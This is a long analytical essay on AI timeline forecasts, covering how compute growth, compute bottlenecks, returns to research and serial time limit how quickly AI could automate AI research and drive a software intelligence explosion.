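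| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
| Compute and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Experiment compute becomes an input | 1 year |
| Other parameters | 1 year |

At most two of the five years come from compute, and some of that is due to slower hiring.

Compute has more influence on the later dates in the forecast. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. A reply to a reader on the AI Futures Project's blog attributes the long tail after 2032 partly to slower growth of compute and staff in later years.

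The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The first reason it lists is a switch to METR's revised time horizon measurements.

The mid-2026 update added two other ways to date the Automated Coder, one from AI companies' revenue and one from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up their programmers. In the simplest version of the uplift method, the uplift minus one doubles at a constant interval. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20:

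doublings needed = log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) ≈ 4.2

time needed = 4.2 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, this gives spring 2028. Compute does not appear in the calculation, but the constant doubling time implies that compute keeps growing as before. If compute's growth rate halved at the start of 2028 and uplift then grew half as fast, in line with the proportional rule of Whitfill and colleagues, the Automated Coder would arrive about four months later. If the Automated Coder required an uplift of 200 instead of 20, the same slowdown would delay it by 21 months, because many more of the doublings would come after 2027.

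The full model lets compute growth vary, but the project did not update its compute inputs between December 2025 and the mid-2026 update. During that time, Brendan Halstead, one of the update's authors, became more optimistic about AI companies' capital spending. The full model now accounts for the training needed to use software improvements.

The update also clarifies that the dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown by governments or companies. The dates still account for limits on chips, which are part of the compute inputs. Halstead gave a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030. Someone who thought there was a one-in-four chance of a deliberate slowdown long enough to rule that out would lower the estimate to 45%.

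### METR's simpler model

Kwa designed his model as a check on the AI Futures Model, with 8 parameters instead of 33. Kwa's model gives a median of 2032 for AI that can do more than 99% of AI research and development. He left out time horizons because the AI Futures Model's forecast depends so heavily on how they grow. In that model, changing how much easier or harder each successive doubling of the horizon gets can move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

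The date in Kwa's model depends most on how quickly software improvements become harder to find and how much AI must improve before it can do the next share of the research. He used one path for compute, so his results do not show what a chip shortage would do. METR's note assumes that software efficiency was improving fivefold a year at the start of 2026 while compute grew 2.6-fold, which gives 13-fold growth in effective compute. As a rough estimate, if compute growth fell to 1.68-fold and software kept its pace, effective compute would grow 8.4-fold a year, which is 17% slower on a logarithmic scale.

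The proportional rule would give a 46% reduction for the same slowdown, because under that rule algorithms slow down too. Kwa's model should fall between the two. Its research output depends on compute as well as labour, but AI does a growing share of the labour, which partly offsets the slower growth of compute.

### Nesov's slowdown after 2028

Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) begins with what it costs to build the computer for a leading training run.

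| Year | Training system | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | Continuing the trend | $140 billion |
| 2030 | Continuing the trend | $770 billion |

The computing power of these systems has grown about 3.55-fold a year since the GPT-4 system in 2022. Most of that growth came from higher spending, because price-performance improved only about 1.4-fold a year. Nesov considers the $140 billion system barely plausible and doubts that anyone will pay for the $770 billion one unless AI has become transformative by then. If spending stops growing, compute grows only as fast as price-performance. The computing power of a typical leading system would have grown about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and another 2,000-fold increase at 1.4-fold a year would take 22 more years, until 2050.

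Cotra's spending ceiling is much higher. American GDP was about $21 trillion in 2020, so 1% of it for five years would exceed $1 trillion, enough to build the system that Nesov doubts anyone will finance. She had in mind something like the Apollo programme, whereas Nesov asks how much a company could justify spending to its investors.

In the comments, Nesov accepted that the largest AI companies would probably get richer over two decades. If spending grew about 10% a year, the second 2,000-fold increase would come around 2045. Another commenter reached a similar growth rate, about 1.55-fold a year, from chip production and efficiency. A third pointed out that chip improvements depend on research budgets, which could shrink if chip sales stopped growing, making the slowdown worse.

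If nobody knows how much compute a breakthrough needs, faster compute growth reaches more of the possible amounts each year. Suppose, for illustration, that each tenfold increase in training compute has a 20% chance of producing transformative AI if earlier increases did not.

| Growth in compute | Chance per year | Years until the total chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 3.55-fold | 12% | 6 |
| 1.68-fold | 5% | 14 |
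| 1.4-fold | 3% | 21 |

The breakthrough is therefore most likely in the years of fast growth. If those years pass without one, the forecaster should expect a long wait, even though nothing has shown the breakthrough to be impossible. Halstead's forecast follows the same pattern, with a 60% chance of the Automated Coder by 2030 and only 20 percentage points more over the following five years.

Better algorithms would partly offset a slowdown in compute growth. If algorithms kept improving 3.5-fold a year, slowing compute growth from 3.55-fold to 1.4-fold a year would reduce the growth rate of effective compute by 37%, compared with 73% for compute alone. Algorithmic progress would probably slow too, but not immediately. One commenter guessed that if compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, progress would not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032.

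The second 2,000-fold increase might also achieve less than the first. Nesov expects developers to run out of natural text to train on around the time compute growth slows. He was unsure whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or mostly brings out those it already has. Time horizons have grown faster since developers expanded reinforcement learning, which suggests it added more than he feared, though the gain may have been a one-time gain.

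### The slowdown and AI revenue in 2026

Nesov guessed that if AI did not improve much beyond its 2025 level, a winning company might earn on the order of $100 billion a year, as today's technology giants do. If AI could do a large part of people's jobs, the market would be worth tens of trillions of dollars. If Dwarkesh's forecast for 2026 is right, Anthropic may already be at the $100 billion level, and its tenfold annual growth is hard to reconcile with a market close to saturation.

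Suppose a company spends half its revenue on training systems and buys a new one every two years. It would need $770 billion in annual revenue to afford a $770 billion system. If Anthropic's revenue were $125 billion a year at the end of 2026, it would have to grow only 1.8-fold a year to reach that level by the end of 2029. OpenAI's planned revenue of $350 billion in 2030 would pay for a system less than half as expensive.

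Revenue in 2026 therefore weakens Nesov's claim that funding must level off around 2029, but doesn't refute it, because by late 2026 lenders were charging some AI companies much higher interest rates and OpenAI was reportedly struggling to complete a funding round. Even a developer with enough money might not be able to buy enough chips. Once AI can take no more wafers from other products, world supply would grow about 1.68-fold a year. If the developer's compute grew at that rate after 2028, the second 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2043. The developer could grow faster for a few years by taking a larger share of the world's chips.

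The philosopher Toby Ord also expects a slowdown, beginning in 2027, and Epoch AI's analysis of lead times points to one soon. A slowdown would be compatible with Epoch AI's finding that existing trends could feasibly continue to 2030, since investors may decide not to build what is feasible.

Developers have also been training each model for longer. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* finds that training time has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Runs longer than about nine months are probably not worthwhile, because a developer that starts later can use better chips and algorithms. Epoch AI expects leading models to reach that limit around 2027. After that, developers would have to add chips faster to keep training compute growing at the same rate.

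### Investment that responds to returns

Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* describes a model in which investment in chips and research increases the compute available to train and run AI, which allows AI to do more kinds of work. The economy then grows faster, and people reinvest part of the gains in chips and research. According to the AI Futures Project, GATE's median settings give 2034 as the year when AI can do almost everything.

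Because of this feedback, if AI can do valuable work before funding levels off, the profits can pay for the compute that Nesov expects to be missing. But the investors in GATE are probably more eager than real ones, as the model's recommendation to invest $25 trillion immediately suggests.

### Comparing the forecasts

The last column gives each forecast's main date. Where there is a basis for it, the column also estimates how far a change in compute would move that date.

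| Forecast | Price of compute | Spending or supply | Does AI success bring more compute? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra (2020) | Computation per dollar doubles every 2.5 years | Spending rises to 1% of GDP | No | 2050 for transformative AI; about 15 months later per tenfold increase still needed if hardware improves half as fast |
| AI 2027, with Dean's compute forecast | Computation per dollar improves 1.4-fold a year | World stock grows 2.25-fold a year, leading company's 3.4-fold | Slightly, through chip design | End of 2027 for superintelligence |
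| AI Futures Model | Included in the compute path | Growth slows over time | No | Mid-2028 for the Automated Coder (Kokotajlo, early 2026); changes involving compute added up to 2 years in 2025 |
| METR's simpler model | Included in the compute path | 2.6-fold a year to 2029, then slowing | No | 2032 for 99% of AI research |
| Nesov | Computation per dollar improves 1.4-fold a year | Spending levels off around 2029 | Yes, funding depends on it | 2050 for the second 2,000-fold increase; 2045 if spending grows 10% a year |
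| GATE | Hardware research improves efficiency | Investment responds to returns | Yes | 2034 for AI that can do almost everything |

None of these forecasts includes a rise in the price of compute like the one in 2026. They can still be right about the quantity of compute, as Dean roughly was, if developers can afford the higher price.

Compute explains much of the gap between older and newer forecasts. Cotra and Davidson both expected compute and algorithms to improve more slowly than they did, and updating the inputs made Davidson's date about a decade earlier.

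Compute explains much less of the disagreement among the newer forecasts. Kwa and the AI Futures Project use similar compute paths, so the four-year gap between Kwa's 2032 and Kokotajlo's 2028 comes mainly from different milestones and different views of how fast AI will automate research. Nesov and the AI Futures Project both expect compute growth to slow around the end of the decade, but they disagree about how likely AI is to automate its own development before then. A forecaster who thinks this will probably happen before the slowdown can misjudge compute growth after 2028 by half and miss the date by only a few months, but the same error could put a forecaster who expects it in the 2040s off by many years.

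## Whether AI researchers can make up for scarce compute

AI systems that take over AI research could propose ideas and write code far faster than people, but they would still need chips to test those ideas. If their work can replace much of the testing, progress can accelerate even if the supply of chips stays the same. If it can't, a company that is short of compute gains little from running more AI researchers, and scarce chips slow progress even after automation.

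In what forecasters call a software intelligence explosion, AI progress accelerates while hardware stays fixed. AI improves its own software, the improved AI does more research, and each round comes faster than the last. This could not happen under the rule that time horizons grow in proportion to compute.

Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that soon after AI R&D was automated, developers would be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Progress would then be much faster than today, but it would keep accelerating only if better AI added research effort faster than new ideas became harder to find.

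### Speed limits on fixed compute

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a constant-elasticity production function. For AI research it is:

Y = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1 ÷ ρ)

Y is the pace of algorithmic progress, K is experiment compute and L is research labour, whether human or AI. All three equal 1 at today's levels. The weight α measures how much compute matters now: 1% more compute raises the pace by α%. The parameter ρ measures how well one input can replace the other, and it determines the elasticity of substitution, σ:

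σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ)

If σ is 2 and labour becomes 10% more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimising company will use about 20% more compute per worker. When σ is above 1, ρ is positive and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative and the amount of either input caps output, however much of the other is added. When σ is exactly 1, ρ is zero and the function becomes K^α × L^(1 − α).

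To find the speed limit, hold compute at 1 and let labour grow without end. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, which leaves:

highest pace = α^(1 ÷ ρ)

With equal weights on labour and compute, ρ = −0.4 and compute held fixed, the pace of research stays below 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7 times today's pace, however much labour a company adds. The table shows how the pace rises as labour grows.

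| Research labour | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 1.38 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000 times | 5.5 | 20 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | No ceiling |

The value of ρ hardly matters until labour has grown at least tenfold, so the early months of automation would provide little evidence of where the ceiling is.

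The ceiling also depends heavily on α. At ρ = −0.4, it falls to 2.8 if compute has a weight of two thirds and rises to 16 if the weight is one third. For OpenAI, Whitfill and colleagues gave experiment compute a weight of one third in one version of their time horizon forecast, while Ho and Whitfill gave it two thirds in a separate 2025 analysis.

### Epoch AI's bottleneck argument

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that a software intelligence explosion is unlikely. Epoch AI would put the chance at about even if researchers' effort were the only input, but researchers also need data from experiments, and experiments need compute. In AI, experiment compute and software efficiency have each grown by a factor of 3 to 4 a year, faster than in other fields of software. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that software progress depends on compute, though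 it accepts that this doesn't show how strongly.

Nobody had a good estimate of σ for AI research, so Epoch AI looked at other industries. One study of American manufacturing estimated the elasticity between labour and capital at 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch AI concluded that an elasticity this low would end the acceleration before software had become ten times as efficient.

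It did not publish the calculation, but Whitfill and colleagues' equation for algorithms gives a similar answer if Y takes the place of experiment compute:

growth of A = today's growth × Y^λ ÷ A^β

If algorithmic efficiency, A, starts at 1, λ and β are both 1, and Y cannot exceed 5.7, growth falls back to today's rate once algorithms are 5.7 times as efficient and keeps falling after that.

Epoch AI also points out that programmers have automated much of their own work, first with software libraries and then with AI tools, without dramatically accelerating science. It calls the evidence low-quality and accepts that σ could be 1 or higher in AI research. Its analysis dates from April 2025 or earlier, before coding agents had taken on much of the work at AI companies.

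### Davidson's replies

Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (April 2025). The economic estimates of ρ he had heard of ranged from −1.2 to −0.15, which with equal weights gives ceilings from about 2 to about 100. He thinks AI research belongs at the top of that range or above it.

One reason is that many of the estimates come from industries such as manufacturing, where the ratio of labour to capital typically varied by only about a factor of two. AI could multiply research labour by thousands, far beyond the range economists have measured. Most estimates also cover short periods. A washing machine factory can do little with extra workers this year, but over a decade its owner can redesign production around them. Long-run estimates of ρ are closer to zero. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their own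 work in days or weeks.

The estimates also consider only additional workers, whereas AI researchers could become smarter and faster too. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median guess was six times. If that is right, better researchers could speed up progress by more than the ceiling of 5.7 without any additional labour or chips. But none of the eight has seen such a situation.

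*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes making AI more efficient from making it more capable. More efficient AI supplies more research labour per chip, while more capable AI can take over tasks that only people could do before. If research needs both the tasks AI can do and the tasks only people can do, a company that only runs more copies of its AI eventually has to wait for its human staff. The paper covers AI replacing human researchers and leaves the other uses of compute in research to later work.

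Davidson's most important reply is that experiments need less compute as algorithms improve. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given quality, a company can run twice as many experiments with models of that quality on the same chips. If labour and experiments both grow in step with algorithmic efficiency, the ceiling set by fixed compute disappears.

A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs count. If each one takes 1% of a company's compute, the company can run at most 100 at a time. Better algorithms make the models in those experiments more capable, but don't let the company run more experiments at once.

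Davidson doubts that researchers need such large experiments, because they may be able to predict the results from smaller ones. He also points out that the world could run far fewer near-frontier experiments in 2025 than ten years earlier, because the largest training runs had grown much faster than the total supply of AI compute. He argues that algorithmic progress should have slowed if those experiments were the bottleneck, and it didn't.

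He also finds the low ceilings implausible in themselves. An unlimited supply of brilliant researchers could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and improve every part of the code, so he doubts the speed-up in progress would be less than tenfold. This is a judgement informed by conversations with AI researchers, and he accepts that a sceptic could simply believe in a low ceiling.

A more theoretical argument is that enough AI researchers could do all of an experiment's arithmetic themselves, so the experiment would need no compute of its own. Substitution is therefore possible in principle, but it would not help a real developer, because the AI researchers also run on chips and would use far more computation than running the experiment directly.

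### What a software explosion would require

Davidson thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He gives a 10% to 40% chance of a software intelligence explosion, which he defines as effective training compute growing at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware.

That definition is demanding, because a 100,000-fold gain is about nine years of progress if algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year, as Whitfill and colleagues estimate. The growth equation above gives how much algorithms could improve in one year with unlimited labour and a fixed number of experiments, starting from 3.5-fold growth and with λ set to 1. The last two columns use different values of the returns to research, λ ÷ β, which measures how much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort.

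| ρ | Highest pace | Gain in a year if λ ÷ β = 1 | Gain in a year if λ ÷ β = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 5.7 | 8-fold | 19-fold |
| −0.2 | 32 | 41-fold | 360-fold |
| −0.1 | 1,024 | 1,300-fold | 240,000-fold |

Only the most favourable combination meets Davidson's definition. The explosion he describes therefore requires a ρ very close to zero, or experiments that need less compute as algorithms improve. If the near-frontier rejoinder is right, even the lower end of his estimate looks high. A 360-fold gain in a year would fall short of his definition but would still be an enormous acceleration, so forecasters shouldn't assume that progress below his threshold would be ordinary.

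Sceptics give similar probabilities. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, leaned against an explosion because he expected strong compute bottlenecks. He still gave about a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold software gain in a year.

### What four AI companies' choices show

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for AI research directly. They first worked out the conditions under which algorithmic progress would keep accelerating indefinitely on fixed hardware once AI can replace human researchers.

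| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ ÷ β is above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | (1 − α) × λ ÷ β is above 1 |
| Below 1 | β is negative, so ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve |

They consider the last condition fairly implausible because it would let human researchers produce an explosion without help from AI. But these conditions concern the long run. With σ slightly below 1, progress could still speed up many times over before reaching the ceiling.

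Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in those years. If the two are easy to substitute, a company should have responded by buying a lot more compute per employee:

% change in compute per employee ≈ σ × % change in (pay ÷ price of compute)

Their 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, gave a σ of 2.58. At that value, compute would not be a bottleneck.

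They then replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, measured as its research compute divided by its training compute. The estimate fell to −0.10. An elasticity of substitution can't be negative, but this estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

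The answers differ because the prices moved in opposite directions. Compute became cheaper relative to researchers' pay, while near-frontier experiments became more expensive because the largest models were growing quickly. Companies spent a rising share of their research budgets on compute. If compute is the input, they were buying more of what had become cheaper, as companies do when inputs are substitutes. But if the input is near-frontier experiments, they spent more as the price rose because they couldn't do without the experiments.

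The near-frontier estimate is the weaker of the two. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for each company's research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. The number of near-frontier experiments per company therefore never changes in their data. Once they control for training compute, only the number of staff can vary with prices. They acknowledge this estimate could be badly wrong.

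The estimate of 2.58 isn't secure either. It fell to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute another way. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1, although its margin of error includes 1. With equal weights, a value of 0.89 would put the ceiling at about 300 times today's pace. Much of the pay data comes from job advertisements and salary websites, and the staff numbers include people who do no research.

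### Returns to research

Even if labour and compute are fairly easy to substitute for each other, an explosion needs high returns to research. The best data in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test every proposed change. The estimated return is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value is probably below 1 but could be above it. The median estimates for four other areas of software are above 1, but each relies on a single average rate of progress. Other economists have put the figure for the whole American economy at about 0.32.

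Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three areas of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports. These estimates treat researchers' effort, measured by the number of published papers, as the only input. Ho and Whitfill also made an estimate for OpenAI that includes compute. They put annual growth at about 3-fold for algorithms, 3.7-fold for compute and 2.3-fold for staff. On a logarithmic scale, with a weight of 0.67 on compute:

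λ ÷ β = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.95

If compute then stops growing and σ is 1, only labour's share of the inputs keeps rising, so the return that counts is:

(1 − 0.67) × 0.95 ≈ 0.3

The same correction reduces their highest central estimate from 1.9 to about 0.6. Limited compute can therefore prevent an explosion even when ρ is zero and the pace has no ceiling. Davidson disagrees and thinks the returns are comfortably high enough for an explosion if ρ is zero. So the dispute is about ρ, the weight of compute, and the value of smarter researchers.

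Faster algorithmic progress would raise these numbers. Ho now thinks software efficiency improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 50-fold. At tenfold, OpenAI's λ ÷ β would be about 2, but the corrected return would be about 0.7, still below the threshold.

### Algorithms that work only at scale

Davidson's case is strongest if researchers can find important improvements with small experiments. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes a University of Chicago study that sorted past advances by whether they help at every scale or only with a lot of compute.

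The team trained a model of about 165 million parameters, a small version of OpenAI's GPT-2, with and without several of these advances. Three of them help at every scale: layer normalisation (which stabilises training), rotary embeddings (which encode word order) and FlashAttention (which speeds up a central calculation). Together, these three cut the compute needed to reach the same training error by a factor of 3.5. According to earlier research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cuts compute by a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale but has little or no benefit at small scale. Josephson estimates that perhaps 99% of the total gain comes from advances that depend on scale.

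That figure depends almost entirely on the transformer, because nearly all the scale-dependent advances the team found were the transformer or developments of it. The team also tested models of only one small size and left out reinforcement learning and other training done after the main run.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek shows how far a company can get with limited compute. The final training run for its V3 model took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips. But Josephson finds that the most important methods DeepSeek used also work best at scale. He also suspects that Davidson's "small" experiments are not very small, since at leading companies they can use dozens or hundreds of H100s. That may be enough to reveal an advance that would not show up on a few chips. A developer with a large but fixed stock of compute could therefore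 still discover some of these advances, as long as new ones don't require a much larger scale than earlier ones did.

Ho describes more direct evidence from Gundlach and colleagues, who tested a modern transformer against the LSTM, an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with 10¹⁵ FLOP of training compute and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If that trend continued to 10²³ FLOP, the efficiency gain would exceed 20,000-fold, and most of it would come from two changes, the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text.

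Between those two test sizes, each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the transformer's advantage by about 2.6. A developer that tripled its training compute in a year would therefore see the transformer's advantage over the old design grow about 1.6-fold without discovering anything new. That part of measured algorithmic progress would stop if compute stopped growing.

This weakens Davidson's historical argument. Scaling up a few old discoveries could have kept measured progress fast even as near-frontier experiments became rarer. But the tests used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the 20,000-fold figure comes from extrapolating the trend over five more orders of magnitude. Ho also thinks much of the measured progress came from better training data, which may depend less on scale. He notes that models improved in the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute.

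*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the past may be a poor guide because developers expected to have more compute every year, so they looked for methods that would work at large scale. If compute stopped growing, they could look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as academic researchers already do. They might then make different discoveries, though nobody knows whether these would be as valuable.

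### How close AI is to speeding itself up

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers led by Tom Cunningham of METR, avoid having to choose a production function. They ask whether AI progress would accelerate if the number of human researchers, the supply of compute and other outside inputs stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and it occurs when:

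return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

The return to research, λ ÷ β, is set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been roughly tripling each year.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Multiplying training compute by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect. The threshold for the remaining term is then:

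1 ÷ (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

Gaining one point on the index takes roughly a 15% improvement in algorithms. With a return of 1, research effort has to grow as fast as algorithmic efficiency to maintain the pace, so each extra point must make research at least 15% more productive. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to raise Anthropic's research productivity by 15%.

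The actual gain in productivity appears to have been about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at about 9% per point.

This comparison is very rough. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. Making staff faster also doesn't speed up research by the same amount, because experiments still need compute. The table changes one assumption at a time.

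| Assumption changed | Gain needed per point | Estimated gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% |
| Staff are only twice as productive, the top of the range in a METR survey | 15% | 4% |
| Staff are four times as productive, but labour has a weight of one third | 15% | 3% |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year, as Ho guesses | 7% | 9% |

The last row shows that uncertainty about the speed of algorithmic progress alone is enough to reverse the conclusion. Research inputs may also be growing faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. If algorithmic progress has not sped up to match, the return to research is lower than 1 and the threshold is higher than 15%.

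The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the effect of each point is probably rising. For example, if staff had gone from twice to four times as productive over the last four points, the gain would be about 19% per point, which is above the threshold. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* also concludes that the gains have not reached the threshold but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

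The condition describes one moment, so progress could speed up when the threshold is crossed and slow again once AI had made the easy improvements or experiments became the bottleneck. In a METR test, an AI agent tried to speed up the training of a small language model. It found improvements cheaply at first, but its progress levelled off after it had spent a few thousand dollars, while human contributors kept finding more at roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain. This result comes from a single run, but it suggests that using more compute for AI researchers soon brings little benefit, at least on this task.

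### An experiment that would settle the dispute

Cunningham and colleagues propose that an AI company measure how well labour can substitute for compute by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of each and comparing how much each team improves the company's algorithms. They warn that this would be expensive. Replacing some of the human researchers with AI ones could lower the cost. It would be cheaper still to ask the company's managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

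Doubling labour is far too small a change to reveal whether the pace of progress has a ceiling. With equal weights, it raises the pace by 38% if ρ is −0.4 and by 41% if ρ is zero, a difference that no manager could judge and few experiments could detect. Establishing the weight on compute would help, because if ρ is zero, doubling labour raises the pace by 59% when compute has a weight of one third, but by only 26% when it has a weight of two thirds.

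To measure ρ, the company would have to change the ratio of compute to researchers by a factor of roughly 100, which it could do by cutting compute instead of adding staff. With equal weights, a team that kept all its researchers but only 1% of its compute would work at about 4% of its normal pace if ρ is −0.4, 6% if it is −0.2 and 10% if it is zero. The teams would need several months to adapt before the company measured their pace. If it measured just after the researchers lost their usual experiments, compute would look harder to replace than it is.

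The company would then have to test the low-compute teams' best methods on larger and larger models. If most of the methods still worked near the frontier, Davidson would be right that researchers can learn from small experiments. If most of them failed, more AI researchers could not make up for a shortage of chips, at least with the methods they now use. Only a few companies have enough compute to run the tests near the frontier.

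## What would still take time if compute were free

If a developer had unlimited free access to today's chips, already installed and powered, it could train far larger models and run every experiment its researchers thought of. But extra chips would not shorten serial time, the time taken by steps that must happen one after another. A training run changes the model in many small steps that must be done in order, and researchers often cannot design an experiment until they have seen the result of the last one.

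A developer's yearly progress is the product of two quantities:

progress per year = progress per development cycle × cycles per year

Free chips could raise the first a great deal, since each new model could be a larger step. Serial time limits the second.

### One development cycle

There is little evidence on how much serial time matters. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* found no direct evidence on how much time-intensive processes could slow progress. The table therefore gives illustrative numbers of days for a developer that takes 180 days to get from an idea to a released model.

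| Stage | Days now | Days with free chips |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a method | 15 | 15 |
| Experiments | 50 | 20 |
| Pretraining | 60 | 15 |
| Reinforcement learning | 25 | 15 |
| Evaluation | 20 | 15 |
| Release | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 180 | 90 |

Researchers choose a method mostly by thinking and talking, so extra chips help only if AI systems do some of the thinking.

Free compute would let a team run many experiments at once, but experiments that depend on earlier results would still have to wait for them. For example, a team with ten yes-or-no design choices could test all 1,024 combinations at once instead of testing one choice after another. If the team got a new idea from those results, it would have to wait until the next round to test it. If each round took at least five days, four rounds would take at least 20 days, however many experiments the team ran in each.

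AI research agents already spend much of their time waiting. *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents can improve another model, found that in one task, waiting and grading took 66% of the elapsed time in a run by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 88% in a run by Kimi K3. If the agents had done all their other work instantly, they would have finished only about 1.5 and 1.1 times as fast. Faster thinking would not shorten the waiting, though more chips could shorten some of it.

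Pretraining, in which the model learns from a huge body of text, runs on many chips at once, and adding more makes it much faster, up to a limit.

Free compute would speed up reinforcement learning less when the tasks are long, because the model has to finish its attempts at a task before it can learn from them. If each attempt takes two hours and the model needs 180 rounds, this stage of training takes 15 days, even if a million attempts run in parallel in each round. With eight-hour attempts, it takes 60 days. Developers can save some time by starting new attempts before the model has learned from the last ones, but those attempts then come from a slightly outdated version of the model. This stage could get longer as developers train AI on longer tasks.

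Testers can run thousands of automated evaluations at once, but people need time to look for unexpected behaviour, and developers need time to fix what they find. Release also involves customers and partners, who would not work faster if compute were free.

With these figures, the most that free chips can do for the pace of development is:

highest speed-up = 180 ÷ 90 = 2

Computer scientists call this kind of limit Amdahl's law. Most of the gain comes early. Making the other 90 days ten times shorter cuts the cycle to 99 days, a speed-up of 1.8 out of a possible 2. The limit depends heavily on how much of the cycle is serial. It would be 6 with only 30 days of serial time and 1.3 with 135 days.

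A developer could also start a new cycle before the last one ended. If each cycle took 90 days and a new one started every 45 days, the developer would release a model every 45 days. But each model would still be based on choices made 90 days earlier, so the developer would wait just as long to learn from the finished model how those choices turned out.

### Why extra chips stop speeding up a training run

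During pretraining, a model processes a batch of text, and the training program then adjusts the model's parameters to improve its predictions. The model can't process the next batch until this adjustment is finished. Developers use more chips mainly by making each batch larger and splitting it among the chips.

A larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of the best adjustment, so the model can take a bigger step. Once the estimate is accurate enough, more text adds little. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, use a formula from earlier research at OpenAI:

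progress per step = greatest possible progress ÷ (1 + noise scale ÷ batch size)

The noise scale measures how much the best adjustment varies from one example to another.

| Batch size, as a multiple of the noise scale | Share of the greatest possible progress |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 91% |
| 100 | 99% |

Increasing the batch size from 1 to 10 makes each training step 1.8 times as useful but takes ten times the computation. Increasing it from 10 to 100 makes each step only 1.1 times as useful, so even a developer with free chips gains almost nothing. The critical batch size is the size at which returns start to fall quickly.

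The formula describes the shape of the curve better than it predicts the critical batch size. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) treats the formula as a useful intuition rather than an exact estimate. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) found that the usual way of measuring the noise scale underestimated the critical batch size by several orders of magnitude.

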